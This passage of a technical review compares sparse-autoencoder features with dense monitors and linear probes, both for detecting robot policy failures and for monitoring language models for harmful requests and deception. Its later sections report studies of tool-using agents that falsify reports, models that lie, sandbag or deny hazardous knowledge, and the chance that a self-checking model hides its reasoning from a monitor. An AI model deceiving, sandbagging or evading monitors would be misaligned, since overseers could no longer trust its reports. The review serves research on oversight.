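A group of features can be less precise than any of its members. Suppose four features each fire on the same 80 correct decisions and on 20 wrong ones, with no overlap between their mistakes. Each has a precision of 0.8, but the group fires on 80 correct decisions and 80 wrong ones, so its precision is 0.5. When a monitor combines many features under one name, researchers therefore have to test the whole group.

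These scores also measure the agent's chosen action, which the dictionary was trained to predict, and not its belief about the rule.

### Missing board states in OthelloGPT

OthelloGPT is a small language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes can decode from its activations whether each square is empty, holds a piece of the player to move, or holds an opponent's piece. We might expect a good dictionary to have features for the same properties.

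*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2024 experiment in which a sparse autoencoder recovered only 9 of 180 board-state features. All nine distinguished empty squares from occupied ones, and none identified whose piece was there. Using earlier layers and separate encoder and decoder weights raised the number to 33. One possible reason so few were recovered is that neighbouring squares often change together, so representing a whole pattern of pieces with one feature takes fewer active features than using one per square. The activations contained the information, but the autoencoder divided it into features differently from the way a person would.

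Du and colleagues nevertheless preferred sparse autoencoders to probes. Across ten training runs, their autoencoders found features for edges and corners in the first layer and for more central squares in later layers, a pattern they couldn't see in their probe results. But they evaluated the autoencoders by counting squares that a feature could classify with an AUROC above 0.7, and the probes by counting neurons whose weights resembled the probe's. Their comparison may show which method gives a clearer picture of a layer, but not which is better at reading a particular square.

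Du and colleagues also looked for features that predict whether a piece is stable, meaning the opponent can no longer flip it. One feature in the second layer predicted stability in the top right corner with an AUROC of 0.95. For the squares below it along the edge, the AUROC fell gradually from 0.91 to 0.85. A feature that detects a piece in that corner would produce roughly this pattern, since a corner piece is always stable and helps make its neighbours stable. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their stability features may be combinations of simpler edge and corner features, and that the results varied between training runs.

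They connect stability with long-term planning, but OthelloGPT was trained on games of random legal moves. Its training did not reward winning, so a stability feature would encode information about the board rather than indicate a strategy.

### How close do these features come to a goal?

Ahmed and colleagues explain MIND's alarms with combinations of named features, as in their earlier example, where "gripper closing next" was on and "gripper near the bowl" was off. This kind of explanation relies on a feature being off. But if "gripper near the bowl" has a recall of 0.3, it is off in 70 percent of the cases where the gripper is near the bowl. Several features with the same name could catch more of these cases, but only if they fire in different ones. An overseer needs to know the recall of the whole group before treating its being off as evidence that the gripper is not near the bowl.

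The decisions that MIND can identify are also close to the robot's immediate actions, namely the direction of movement along each axis and the command to the gripper. On the real robot, π0.5 outputs ten steps at a time at 20 steps per second, so the decision features cover at most the next half second. The state concepts include the phase of the task and whether the robot has grasped or lifted an object, but not which object the policy intends to pick up. An overseer would need to know that in scenes like those of Jiang and colleagues, where policies ignored a changed instruction.

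Some features seem to respond to the requested object. When Swann and colleagues encoded the words of the instruction separately, they found one feature that was active on nouns and never on the camera images. Another responded to the word "pot" and to images of pots and lids, so it might help connect the instruction with an object in view. They classed this feature as memorised because its strongest image activations came only from recordings with pots and lids. Fewer than ten features per layer in these word-level dictionaries showed signs of being general.

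Automatic labelling could easily miss a feature for the target. Jin and colleagues score every live feature against moments when the robot's movement changes, such as a grasp or a release. They subtract each feature's average over a short period around each of these moments, then look for features that spike, switch on or switch off. A feature that represents the target throughout the rollout would have almost no change left to score. They also note that their method can miss a switch from one object to another if the arm's path stays the same.

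Grant and colleagues' labelling method is better suited to lasting features. They compare tasks that involve a concept with tasks that don't:

score = standardised difference in activation × share of samples in which the feature is active

A constant "target is the butter" feature could score highly here, but so could a feature for the butter's usual location. Moving the butter, as Zhang and colleagues did with their objects, would distinguish the two.

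Features that predict future events might reach further ahead. Mai and colleagues classed at most 1.2 percent of live features in direct VLA policies as predictive. In LingBot-VA, a world-action model that imagines future images before choosing an action, the share was 53 percent in the part that holds the imagined future. The method explains some of this difference, because a feature counts as predictive partly if its direction resembles later activations, and this part of LingBot-VA exists to predict them. The policy also isn't necessarily trying to bring about the future it imagines.

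Each of these features concerns a single task or game. LIBERO recordings last about 160 steps on average and DROID recordings about 280, and the instruction sets a new goal each time. The researchers didn't look for a goal that persists across tasks, and these policies had little opportunity to form one.

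## Do sparse features detect robot failures better than a dense monitor?

In most tests so far, sparse features and dense monitors have detected robot failures about equally well. In the most detailed comparison, Ahmed and colleagues tested their system MIND, which raises a failure alarm from named features, against a dense monitor, an alarm trained on the full activation vector. MIND's main advantage is that an overseer can trace its linear alarm back to named concepts, although the overseer often can't tell from them what went wrong.

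### How MIND raises an alarm

MIND uses only features that its naming rule has matched to a concept. At every step, it records five numbers for each of them:

- **Activity:** 1 if the feature is on at any position in the layer, and 0 otherwise.
- **Three running means:** the share of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which the feature was on.
- **Switching rate:** how often the feature turned on or off over the last 16 frames.

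A "bowl grasped" feature that stays on while the arm carries the bowl builds up high running means. An "arm going down next" feature that flickers while the arm hovers over the table gets a high switching rate. MIND puts all these numbers into one list, z, and computes

score = w·z + w₀

Logistic regression sets the weights w and the constant w₀ to separate frames of successful rollouts from frames of failed ones. A failed rollout contributes only the frames after its failure began, since the policy may have been doing well until then. Ahmed and colleagues date the start of a failure to the last time the robot drops the object or the step by which 90 percent of successful rollouts had reached the stage that the failed rollout never reaches, whichever came first.

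MIND's alarm threshold is the score at which 5 percent of the successful training rollouts would cause a false alarm. MIND raises the alarm once the score has stayed above the threshold for three frames in a row.

Every number in the list belongs to a named feature, but the names are less reliable here than in the retest on new rollouts. The alarm doesn't exclude features whose names failed that retest. It also counts a feature as active at any strength above zero, even though the name may have been established only for activations above 30 percent of the feature's maximum strength.

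### Tracing an alarm to concepts

Because the score is a weighted sum, an overseer can split it exactly:

score − average score = sum of weight × (current value − average value)

The averages come from frames of successful rollouts. MIND adds up the terms for all features with the same name to get that concept's contribution to the alarm.

The table works through the earlier example of a gripper that closes short of a bowl, with invented figures and one number per concept:

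| Concept | Number used | Weight | Current value | Average value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closing next | running mean | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | +1.0 |
| Bowl grasped | running mean | −2 | 0 | 0.4 | +0.8 |
| Gripper near the bowl | running mean | −1 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Arm going down next | switching rate | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 |

The contributions add up to 2.3. If an average successful frame scores −2, this frame scores 0.3, which is above a threshold of 0. The two largest contributions come from a decision to close the gripper and the absence of any sign of a grasp. In the record, "gripper near the bowl" was off when "gripper closing next" came on, so the diagnosis is that the policy decided to close the gripper too early.

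"Bowl grasped" adds 0.8 even though its feature never came on. A feature can be off while its concept is true (see the previous section), but the averages partly correct for this. If the feature is on in only a few of the frames where the robot holds the bowl, its average value is close to zero, so its being off adds little unless its weight is very large.

Real alarms can be harder to interpret. In one OpenVLA rollout with the same bowl task, the alarm came at step 66, which was 32 steps after the failure began. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30 percent of the evidence and a forward movement for 13 percent. The largest share, 32 percent, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame. An overseer can learn from this inactivity that something is unusual, but little about what it is.

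### Results against the dense monitor

The dense monitor used the same failure labels and the same way of setting thresholds, and it also received running means of its inputs. The table gives AUROCs with 95 percent intervals, and the share of successful rollouts with a false alarm:

| Policy and task | Dense monitor | Named features | False alarms, dense | False alarms, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
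| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) | 1.00 (0.99–1.00) | 2% | 3% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 0.91 (0.81–0.98) | 0.89 (0.78–0.96) | 7% | 5% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0.92 (0.84–0.99) | 0.92 (0.83–0.99) | 7% | 5% |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (0.52–0.67) | 0.58 (0.50–0.65) | 4% | 4% |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 (0.48–0.77) | 0.72 (0.63–0.81) | 3% | 2% |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 0.988 (0.973–0.999) | 0.991 (0.980–1.000) | 6% | 3% |
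| π0.5, real robot, stove | 0.74 (0.45–0.93) | 0.70 (0.44–0.95) | 13% | 13% |
| π0.5, real robot, cups | 0.61 (0.32–0.85) | 0.60 (0.33–0.86) | 13% | 0% |

The intervals for the named features and the dense monitor overlap in every row. The named features compare best on π0.5 in simulation, where they caught 99 percent of failures and the dense monitor caught 95 percent. Their median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the dense monitor.

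These differences come from a small test of 77 failed and 88 successful rollouts. The percentages correspond to 76 failures caught instead of 73, and three false alarms instead of five. A reduction of this size in false alarms would be valuable if it held up in a larger test. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) estimated in *RESCUE* that even an ideal detector that stops and restarts the robot could tolerate a false alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3 percent in their simulated tasks.

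MIND's best result, on π0.5, also comes from a tree-based monitor, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests instead of a weighted sum, so the exact split into concepts doesn't apply to it. It is unclear from the paper whether the dense monitor remained linear in this comparison. If it did, some of the difference could come from the trees rather than the sparse features.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried a fused monitor on OpenVLA. It takes the highest of three scores computed from the named features. It had the best AUROC on LIBERO-Object (0.93) and LIBERO-Goal (0.97), but on the real robot it scored 0.68 on the stove task and 0.43 on the cup task. Other variants reached 0.84 (0.64–1.00) on the stove task and 0.70 (0.49–0.90) on the cup task. Ahmed and colleagues had planned these variants in advance but report the best one for each task, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

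The robot recordings contain little evidence of failure for any monitor to use. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14 percent of its frames came after the failure began, compared with 64 to 66 percent for OpenVLA. The number of attempts probably matters less, because when Ahmed and colleagues cut the OpenVLA data to the same number of attempts as the robot data, the named features still had a median AUROC of 0.86 to 1.00.

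### Two linear classifiers with different inputs

MIND's standard alarm is a linear classifier. It needs the same failure labels as the dense monitor, plus concept labels to name the features. An overseer could split a linear dense monitor's score into contributions from each input just as exactly, so the main advantage of MIND's named features is that the overseer can understand what each input means. Learning that coordinate 2,071 of a dense monitor contributed 0.4 would not help anyone understand the failure.

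The two alarms still differ. Each feature's activity is a linear probe with a cut-off, so a weighted sum of activities can express some patterns that a weighted sum of raw coordinates can't. But the dictionary loses information. On LIBERO-Spatial, it left about 22 percent of the variation in the activations unexplained at new starting arrangements, and MIND then discards every unnamed feature. The similar AUROCs suggest that the named features kept most of what a linear monitor needs to detect these failures.

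In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) found a similar tie without naming the features first. They averaged OpenVLA's first-layer activations over the image positions and trained two logistic predictors, one on these averages and one on 2,048 sparse features computed from them. Both used running means over 40 steps. On held-out rollouts of ten long tasks, the AUROC was 0.81 with the sparse features and 0.80 with the averaged activations.

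They also tested whether the warnings came in time. They estimated the point of no return, after which the policy almost never recovers, by restoring saved simulator states and letting the policy try again. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.71 (0.62–0.79) for the sparse features and 0.65 (0.57–0.74) for the raw activations. Sparse features may have an advantage, but the intervals overlap. One threshold caught 88 percent of failures before the point of no return but caused false alarms in 64 percent of successful rollouts. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 14 percent and timely detections to 33 percent.

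Both predictors may have relied partly on recognising the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 80 percent of rollouts on one of the ten tasks and only 12 percent on another. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.843 on a separate set of 500 LIBERO rollouts for a reference predictor that used only each task's failure rate in other rollouts. A monitor can therefore score well across tasks without detecting how the current attempt is going.

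### How much of the result comes from memory?

Ahmed and colleagues tested how much the record of past steps helps MIND by removing the running means and the switching rate, leaving only each feature's current activity. MIND's AUROC fell by 0.08 on LIBERO-Object, from 0.89 to 0.81, and by 0.13 on LIBERO-Goal, from 0.92 to 0.79. These drops are much larger than the differences between the named features and the dense monitor, which were 0.02 on LIBERO-Object and zero on LIBERO-Goal.

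Memory clearly matters, but it isn't specific to sparse features. The dense monitor also had running means, and Ahmed and colleagues didn't test it without them. If they had given memory only to MIND, its sparse features could have looked much better than they are.

*SAFE* (2025) describes two other detectors that accumulate evidence over time. Both are small classifiers that turn a policy's last-layer activations into a failure score. SAFE-MLP scores each step separately and adds up the results, while SAFE-LSTM keeps a learned summary of earlier steps. When Bhardwaj and colleagues allowed false alarms in 5 percent of successful rollouts, SAFE-LSTM had caught 37 percent of failures halfway through the rollout and SAFE-MLP had caught 8 percent. Their progress probe, which has no memory, had caught 19 percent, so the kind of memory a detector uses apparently matters as much as whether it has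 any.

A monitor with memory can also score better by tracking how long a rollout has lasted. Successful rollouts usually stop when the robot finishes, while failed ones continue to the time limit. Li and colleagues tested an alarm that only counted steps. On PushT, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the step counter's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm) was 0.971, compared with 0.712 for the failure detector FIPER. In 816 new rollouts with GR00T N1.7, changing nothing except when the rollouts stopped raised the step counter's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965.

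MIND doesn't receive the step number, and it raises alarms much earlier than a simple timer. A timer that raised the alarm once a rollout had run longer than 95 percent of the successful ones took a median of 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, depending on the task, compared with 10 to 28 steps for MIND.

Length could still raise the AUROCs for whole rollouts, because the score is more likely to reach a high value at some point in a longer rollout. Ahmed and colleagues ruled this out for LingBot-VLA by scoring only the opening frames, where length alone gives an AUROC of 0.50. The monitors did much worse on those frames, but the drop doesn't isolate the effect of length, because many failures came later. In the pot task, 58 of the 91 failures happened after both arms had grasped the pot, which was after the frames the monitors could use.

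### A correct alarm with the wrong explanation

After an alarm, MIND sends a language model a text summary of the record and prompts it for a short diagnosis. The summary includes when each named concept was active, what a successful rollout would normally show by then, and which concepts contributed most to the alarm. These top contributors are fairly stable. When Ahmed and colleagues refitted the monitor on resampled data, the top concept stayed among the three largest contributors in a median of 90 to 95 percent of refits.

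On OpenVLA, 85 to 89 percent of the model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and movement matched the record. But judged against the simulator, its diagnoses gave the right category for only 15 of 48 failures. A mechanical rule that used the same record was right for 16. The two results aren't independent, because the prompt included the rule's answer and the model kept it in 41 cases.

The gap between detection and diagnosis is largest on LIBERO-Spatial, where the monitor had an AUROC of 1.00 but diagnosed only 2 of 19 failures correctly. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the wrong diagnoses to missing concepts for the task phases that would distinguish the types of failure. An exact split of the score shows which inputs raised it, but it can't identify a cause that has no named feature.

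On the real robot, the diagnosis was right for 3 of the 8 stove failures that the labels could classify. It often confused failing to grasp the lid with grasping it but failing to place it, because features named for holding the lid activated briefly while the hand was empty. The policy may have wrongly represented the lid as held, which an overseer would want to know, or the features may have been poorly named. We can't tell which from the record alone.

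Even so, SAFE gives less information, since its single score doesn't describe the failure. But it needs no concept labels, and one detector can cover several tasks. With OpenVLA on ten long LIBERO tasks, SAFE-MLP had an AUROC of 0.73 both on tasks from its training data and on new ones. Ahmed and colleagues tested on different tasks, so the figures don't show which method is more accurate.

### A wrong goal can look like success

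All these monitors detect task failure, which is different from detecting a wrong goal. A robot that drops the butter may have had the right goal, and the monitors may miss a robot that smoothly picks up the milk instead.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) acknowledges this limit in its own detector, which needs no examples of failure. One score measures how far the policy's last-layer activations are from those in the training data, and the other measures how much its successive movement plans disagree where they overlap. The detector raises a single alarm if either score is too high, so it can miss a policy that ignores its instruction while producing familiar activations and consistent plans.

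MIND may have the same weakness. If a policy kept pursuing the original object after the instruction changed, as in Jiang and colleagues' trials, MIND's features for approaching, grasping and lifting could activate in their usual order. MIND might still detect such failures if its training data included some, but Ahmed and colleagues didn't test it on rollouts where the policy competently pursued the wrong target.

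In an audit of 193 failed rollouts by the robot policy Xiaomi-Robotics-1, described in *Body and Soul* (2026), the robot chose the wrong target in an estimated 24 percent of failures. A monitor could miss all of these wrong-target failures and still have a high AUROC if it detected the others well.

Checking the object itself may be easier than inferring the goal from activations. In a small test, the monitor in *FRAMES* (2026) used camera images to check whether a humanoid robot had lifted the requested red box or a blue one, and it classified all 20 trials correctly. But it identifies the box only after the robot has lifted it. A monitor based on activations might give an earlier warning if its training data included rollouts in which the robot competently pursued the wrong target.

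## Do sparse features beat linear probes at monitoring language models?

Sparse features usually do not beat linear probes. The largest direct comparisons come from language models, and in most of them a linear probe on the full activation matches or slightly beats a classifier built on sparse features. Ahmed and colleagues found much the same in robots. Sparse features have done better than probes in some tests on long texts, and they have helped researchers notice faults in training data.

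These results apply fairly directly to a language model that uses software tools, because such a model is a policy. They also matter for VLA policies such as π0.5, which contain a language model. But most of the tests are about a property of the input text, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. This is more like decoding the object named in an instruction than predicting which object a robot will pick up. How the two methods perform with scarce labels, wrong labels and unfamiliar conditions should still carry over, because the classifiers work the same way on any network's activations.

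### 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, which included spotting spam, recognising computer code and deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another. They recorded the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight language model from Google, at the last position of each text. Their SAE probe is a linear classifier that takes a few feature strengths as input:

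1. Encode each activation with a ready-made dictionary of 16,000 to 1 million features.
2. Find the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differs most between positive and negative training examples.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the strengths of those features.

The researchers expected this to help most when good training data are scarce. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in a small dataset than a probe on the full activation.

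With 113 tasks and several kinds of probe, SAE probes will do best on some tasks by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated an overseer who has five standard methods, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks, and picks the one that does best on validation data. They measured the chosen method's AUROC on separate test data, then repeated the process with SAE probes among the options. The change in test AUROC shows how much SAE probes add for someone who already has the other methods.

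With plenty of balanced data, the simulated overseer picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Harder conditions didn't help:

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Imbalanced data | Positives made up 5 to 95 percent of examples | No average gain |
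| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

The validation data would have misled the overseer in the last two conditions, so the researchers compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe.

One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for English but didn't indicate this limit. Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model rank features by relevance so that they could drop the ones that looked accidental. This raised the AUROC on shifted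 data by 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it.

This study varied both label quality and distribution shift. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that evaluations like this one may underestimate SAE probes because they mostly use clean labels and little distribution shift, but that objection isn't convincing here. The shifted data covered only eight tasks, though, and the result could differ for other kinds of shift.

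### Combining evidence from a whole text

Kantamneni and colleagues' main tests used only the last position of each text, which can miss something that appears early, such as one threatening sentence in a long email. Max-pooling instead takes the highest strength each feature reaches anywhere in the text. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used max-pooling.

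On 60 of the tasks, max-pooling raised the share that SAE probes won from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. But the opposing probes still saw only the last position. Max-pooling works poorly on raw activations, since a high value in a single coordinate rarely means anything, so Kantamneni and colleagues gave the linear side a better way to combine positions:

score = sum over positions of weight × (v·h)

Here v is an ordinary probe direction, and a second learned direction determines the weight of each position. The weights add up to 1. When both SAE probes and the probes they were compared with could be either pooled or last-position, SAE probes won only 8.7 percent of the tasks. More than half of their apparent advantage had come from comparing them with a weak alternative.

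*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that the positive and negative results in this literature needn't conflict, because the studies differ in how they combine positions, which features they keep and what they compare those features with. How to combine positions matters for robot policies too.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE probes would be better at detecting harmful requests to a language model when the data was unfamiliar. Some of the harmful requests included a jailbreak, which is extra text intended to make the model comply. Some harmless requests contained alarming text but only asked the model to count the words in it. The unfamiliar test set came from different sources than the 4,046 training examples, and it used jailbreaks and ways of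 making harmless requests look harmful that were absent from them.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single feature did much worse. Classifiers with five or more features nearly matched the linear probe on familiar data, but their performance dropped more on the shifted set. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

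Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations to see whether the dictionary had discarded anything useful. The AUROC of these probes was lower than that of probes on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar test data and 0.048 on the shifted set. The part of the activation that a dictionary misses may therefore seem unimportant on familiar data but matter when the data shifts.

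They suggest four possible reasons why the SAE probes lost:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect dictionary wouldn't isolate it.
- The dictionary may have learned the relevant concepts imprecisely.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from it.
- It may represent misleading cues just as clearly as the real signal, which would give a small classifier no reason to prefer the real one.

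Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these reasons. The test on rebuilt activations supports the second and third, both of which better dictionaries might fix, but it can't rule out the first. The linear probe's score was also so close to perfect that an SAE probe could hardly do better, so this task could show only whether sparse features did worse. After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

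### Asking the model a question first

The most favourable results for SAE probes come from OpenAI's *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), which used GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Its SAE probe used max-pooling and up to 1,000 features from a dictionary of about 512,000.

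They compared it with an ordinary last-position probe and with a method they call prompted probing. In prompted probing, they added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and trained a linear probe on the activation at the position where the model would begin its answer. The question makes the model more likely to gather relevant information from the whole text at that position.

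Prompted probing generally needed the fewest labelled examples. With plenty of examples, the SAE probe did about as well, and both usually beat the ordinary probe. On film reviews, however, the SAE probe did worse than the others when examples were scarce. The model apparently sums up a review's sentiment at the end, so pooling across positions mostly added noise. The ordinary probe read only the last position, so some of the SAE probe's advantage on the other tasks may come from pooling, as it did for Kantamneni and colleagues.

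For both harassment and violence, Tillman and Mossing also trained probes on English texts and tested them on other languages, and trained probes on single messages and tested them on conversations. In two of these four tests, SAE probes did worse on the unfamiliar data than ordinary probes that were equally good on familiar data. Prompted probes did at least as well as the ordinary ones in all four.

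Training the dictionary took 136 billion tokens of text, plus 7.7 billion more from conversations, but running it afterwards takes comparatively little compute. Prompted probing needs no dictionary, but the model has to process the text again together with the question. Using both methods together brought no substantial further gain.

The added question might also prompt the model to hide what it was doing if the monitor and the policy share weights, as they do when a model checks its own work. Probes on activations the model has already computed avoid this problem. It is also unclear how to put such a question to a robot policy trained only to output movements.

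### One to ten examples of bad behaviour

An overseer may have thousands of records of normal behaviour and only a few of the behaviour that the monitor should catch. Most tests with scarce data shrink both classes together, which wastes the normal records. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes with one to ten positive examples and either the same number of negatives or all the available negatives (1,750 for detecting spam and 340 for detecting dishonest answers).

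The extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 on average for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, they raised the share of positives caught by 9.3 and 3.4 percentage points, respectively. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains in AUROC were close to zero. On spam text messages, which differed from the emails in the training data, extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but reduced the share caught by 3.1 points.

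Tyagi and Heimersheim then had a language model write more spam emails based on the few real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. At ten or twenty times the original number, average performance fell, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails. But SAE probes kept improving, perhaps because their few features were less sensitive to that style.

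These averages cover the five best of 13 probe variants, which included both linear and SAE probes. They are therefore evidence about how to train a probe, but they don't establish which kind is better. For a robot that rarely fails, the lesson would be to keep every successful rollout in the training data.

### Deception in new situations

Detecting deception is closer to monitoring a policy's goal than most of the tasks above, because it concerns what the model is doing with a text. In *AgentDecept*'s tests of tool-using agents, a linear probe detected falsified reports with an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8 percent of the bad runs at a 2 percent false alarm rate and 18.9 percent at 1 percent. The probe used activations from a second model that reread the agents' records, not from the agents themselves, so it detected how the second model represented the deception.

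Probes for deception often fail on new kinds of lie. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes five probes trained on pairs of identical answers, where only the instructions made one answer deceptive. Three had a perfect AUROC on similar examples. Four scored above 0.95 on a second dataset, where the instructions also determined which cases were deceptive. On a third dataset, where deception depended on the content of the answer, the best probe reached only 0.706. The probes may have learned to detect an instruction to lie, much as a probe for a robot's target can detect the object named in the robot's instructions.

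Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether sparse features make such probes more general. They used one layer of Gemma-2-27B and trained logistic regressions on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, once with the full activations and once with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. They then tested both on four other kinds of lie:

| Kind of lie | Full activations | Sparse features |
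|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about the model itself | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying knowledge of a user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The figures are AUROCs, so neither method produced a usable monitor for three of the four kinds of lie. On the last kind, both probes tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. A better-trained probe could find the relevant information, however. Moustafa and colleagues asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive and trained a new probe on examples of the same kind of lie. The AUROC was then 0.61 to 0.92 with full activations and almost the same with sparse features. The training examples therefore mattered far more than whether the probe used full activations or sparse features.

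Yoo and Skapars (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a chance to lie, then tested the probes on reports about insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly at a task). They split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, to find out which parts carried over to the new tests. Like a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, principal components come from unlabelled data, but there are no more of them than the layer has coordinates, and the method does not push most of them to zero on a given input.

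A language model read the examples at each end of the top 100 components, described the contrast and rated how likely it was to matter for deception elsewhere. It gave a high rating to the contrast between deflecting a question and answering it in detail, and a low one to the contrast between talk of medical leave and talk of project status. Yoo and Skapars trained a new probe on the 19 components with the highest rating, without using any data from the new situations. To find out how much better a choice of components could be, they also searched for the best subset using labelled examples from those situations:

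| Test | Full activation | 19 components chosen by description | Best subset found with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On a third test, the full probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. The components that the original probe relied on most transferred no better than the full activation, so one can't find the useful components from the probe's weights alone.

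Researchers had hoped that sparse features would let someone discard misleading cues before training. Here, discarding them worked without a sparse autoencoder, although on only one model and one set of training scenarios. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar with sparse features and got much smaller gains, but on different tasks, so we can't tell whether the features or the tasks explain the difference.

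### New combinations of familiar concepts

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that linear probes and SAE encoders can both fail when familiar concepts appear in a new combination, even if the layer contains enough information to identify them. Their smallest example stores three concepts in a layer with two numbers, x and y, and at most two concepts are on at once.

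The following version uses invented labels and directions. Let the strengths of "deception", "finance" and "medicine" be z₁, z₂ and z₃, each between 0 and 1:

(x, y) = z₁(1, 0) + z₂(0, 1) + z₃(−1, −1)

The monitor should raise an alarm when z₁ is above 0.5. The training data contain deception with finance, and finance with medicine, but never deception with medicine. When deception occurs with finance, x equals z₁, and when finance occurs with medicine, x is never above zero, so the linear rule "x > 0.5" is right on every training example.

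Suppose the model deceives someone about medicine, with z₁ = 0.9 and z₃ = 0.8. The activation is (0.1, −0.8), and the rule raises no alarm because x is only 0.1. If all strengths are equally likely, the rule catches a quarter of the strong deception about medicine. No single linear rule matches both topics, because the correct rule is x > 0.5 for finance and x − y > 0.5 for medicine.

An SAE encoder has the same problem, because each feature also depends on a single weighted sum. For deception, the formula max(0, x) fits the training data perfectly, but it gives 0.1 in the new case, where the true strength is 0.9. A formula that works for every combination must take the largest of 0, x and x − y, which needs two weighted sums. So even if the training data included deception about medicine, a single encoder feature couldn't get every case right.

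Per-input sparse coding runs a new search for each activation instead of applying a fixed formula. It looks for the strengths of the dictionary's directions that rebuild the activation with the smallest total. For (0.1, −0.8), it correctly finds 0.9 for deception, 0 for finance and 0.8 for medicine. Because the three directions add up to zero, raising all three strengths equally would also rebuild the activation exactly, but with a larger total.

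The method depends on the concepts being sparse. If all three were on with a strength of 0.5, the activation would be (0, 0), the same as if none were on.

Theory suggests that real layers may have a similar problem. Suppose a network stores a million concepts and 100 are on at once. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that a nonlinear search would need a layer of about 920 numbers to recover them, while linear probes would need about 20,000. A layer of 4,096 numbers, as in OpenVLA, would then be large enough for the search but too small for the probes. These estimates are rough because they set the unknown constants in the formulas to one and assume suitably random directions. They also apply to recovering all the concepts, whereas an overseer may need only one, and that one may be easy to read.

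### Would a better dictionary help?

Per-input coding needs a good dictionary, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that learning one was the harder part. They ran simulations with up to 10,000 concepts. When they supplied the true directions for the coding, a classifier using the resulting strengths was right about 97 percent of the time on new combinations, regardless of the number of concepts. When they instead learned the dictionary by alternating between per-input coding and small changes to the directions, accuracy was 92 percent with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83 percent for a linear probe. With more concepts, the learned dictionary became much less accurate, and the method did worse than the linear probe.

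The search didn't meaningfully improve on the original encoders when it used dictionaries that sparse autoencoders had learned. An overseer therefore couldn't expect to fix an existing SAE monitor just by replacing its encoder.

On real language models the differences were small. Across eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8 percent for per-input coding, 95.6 percent for linear probes and 94.6 percent for SAE probes. On the smaller Pythia-70M, it was 92.4 percent for per-input coding and 92.2 percent for both kinds of probe. None of these tasks withheld a combination of concepts from training, so they don't test the case where per-input coding should help most.

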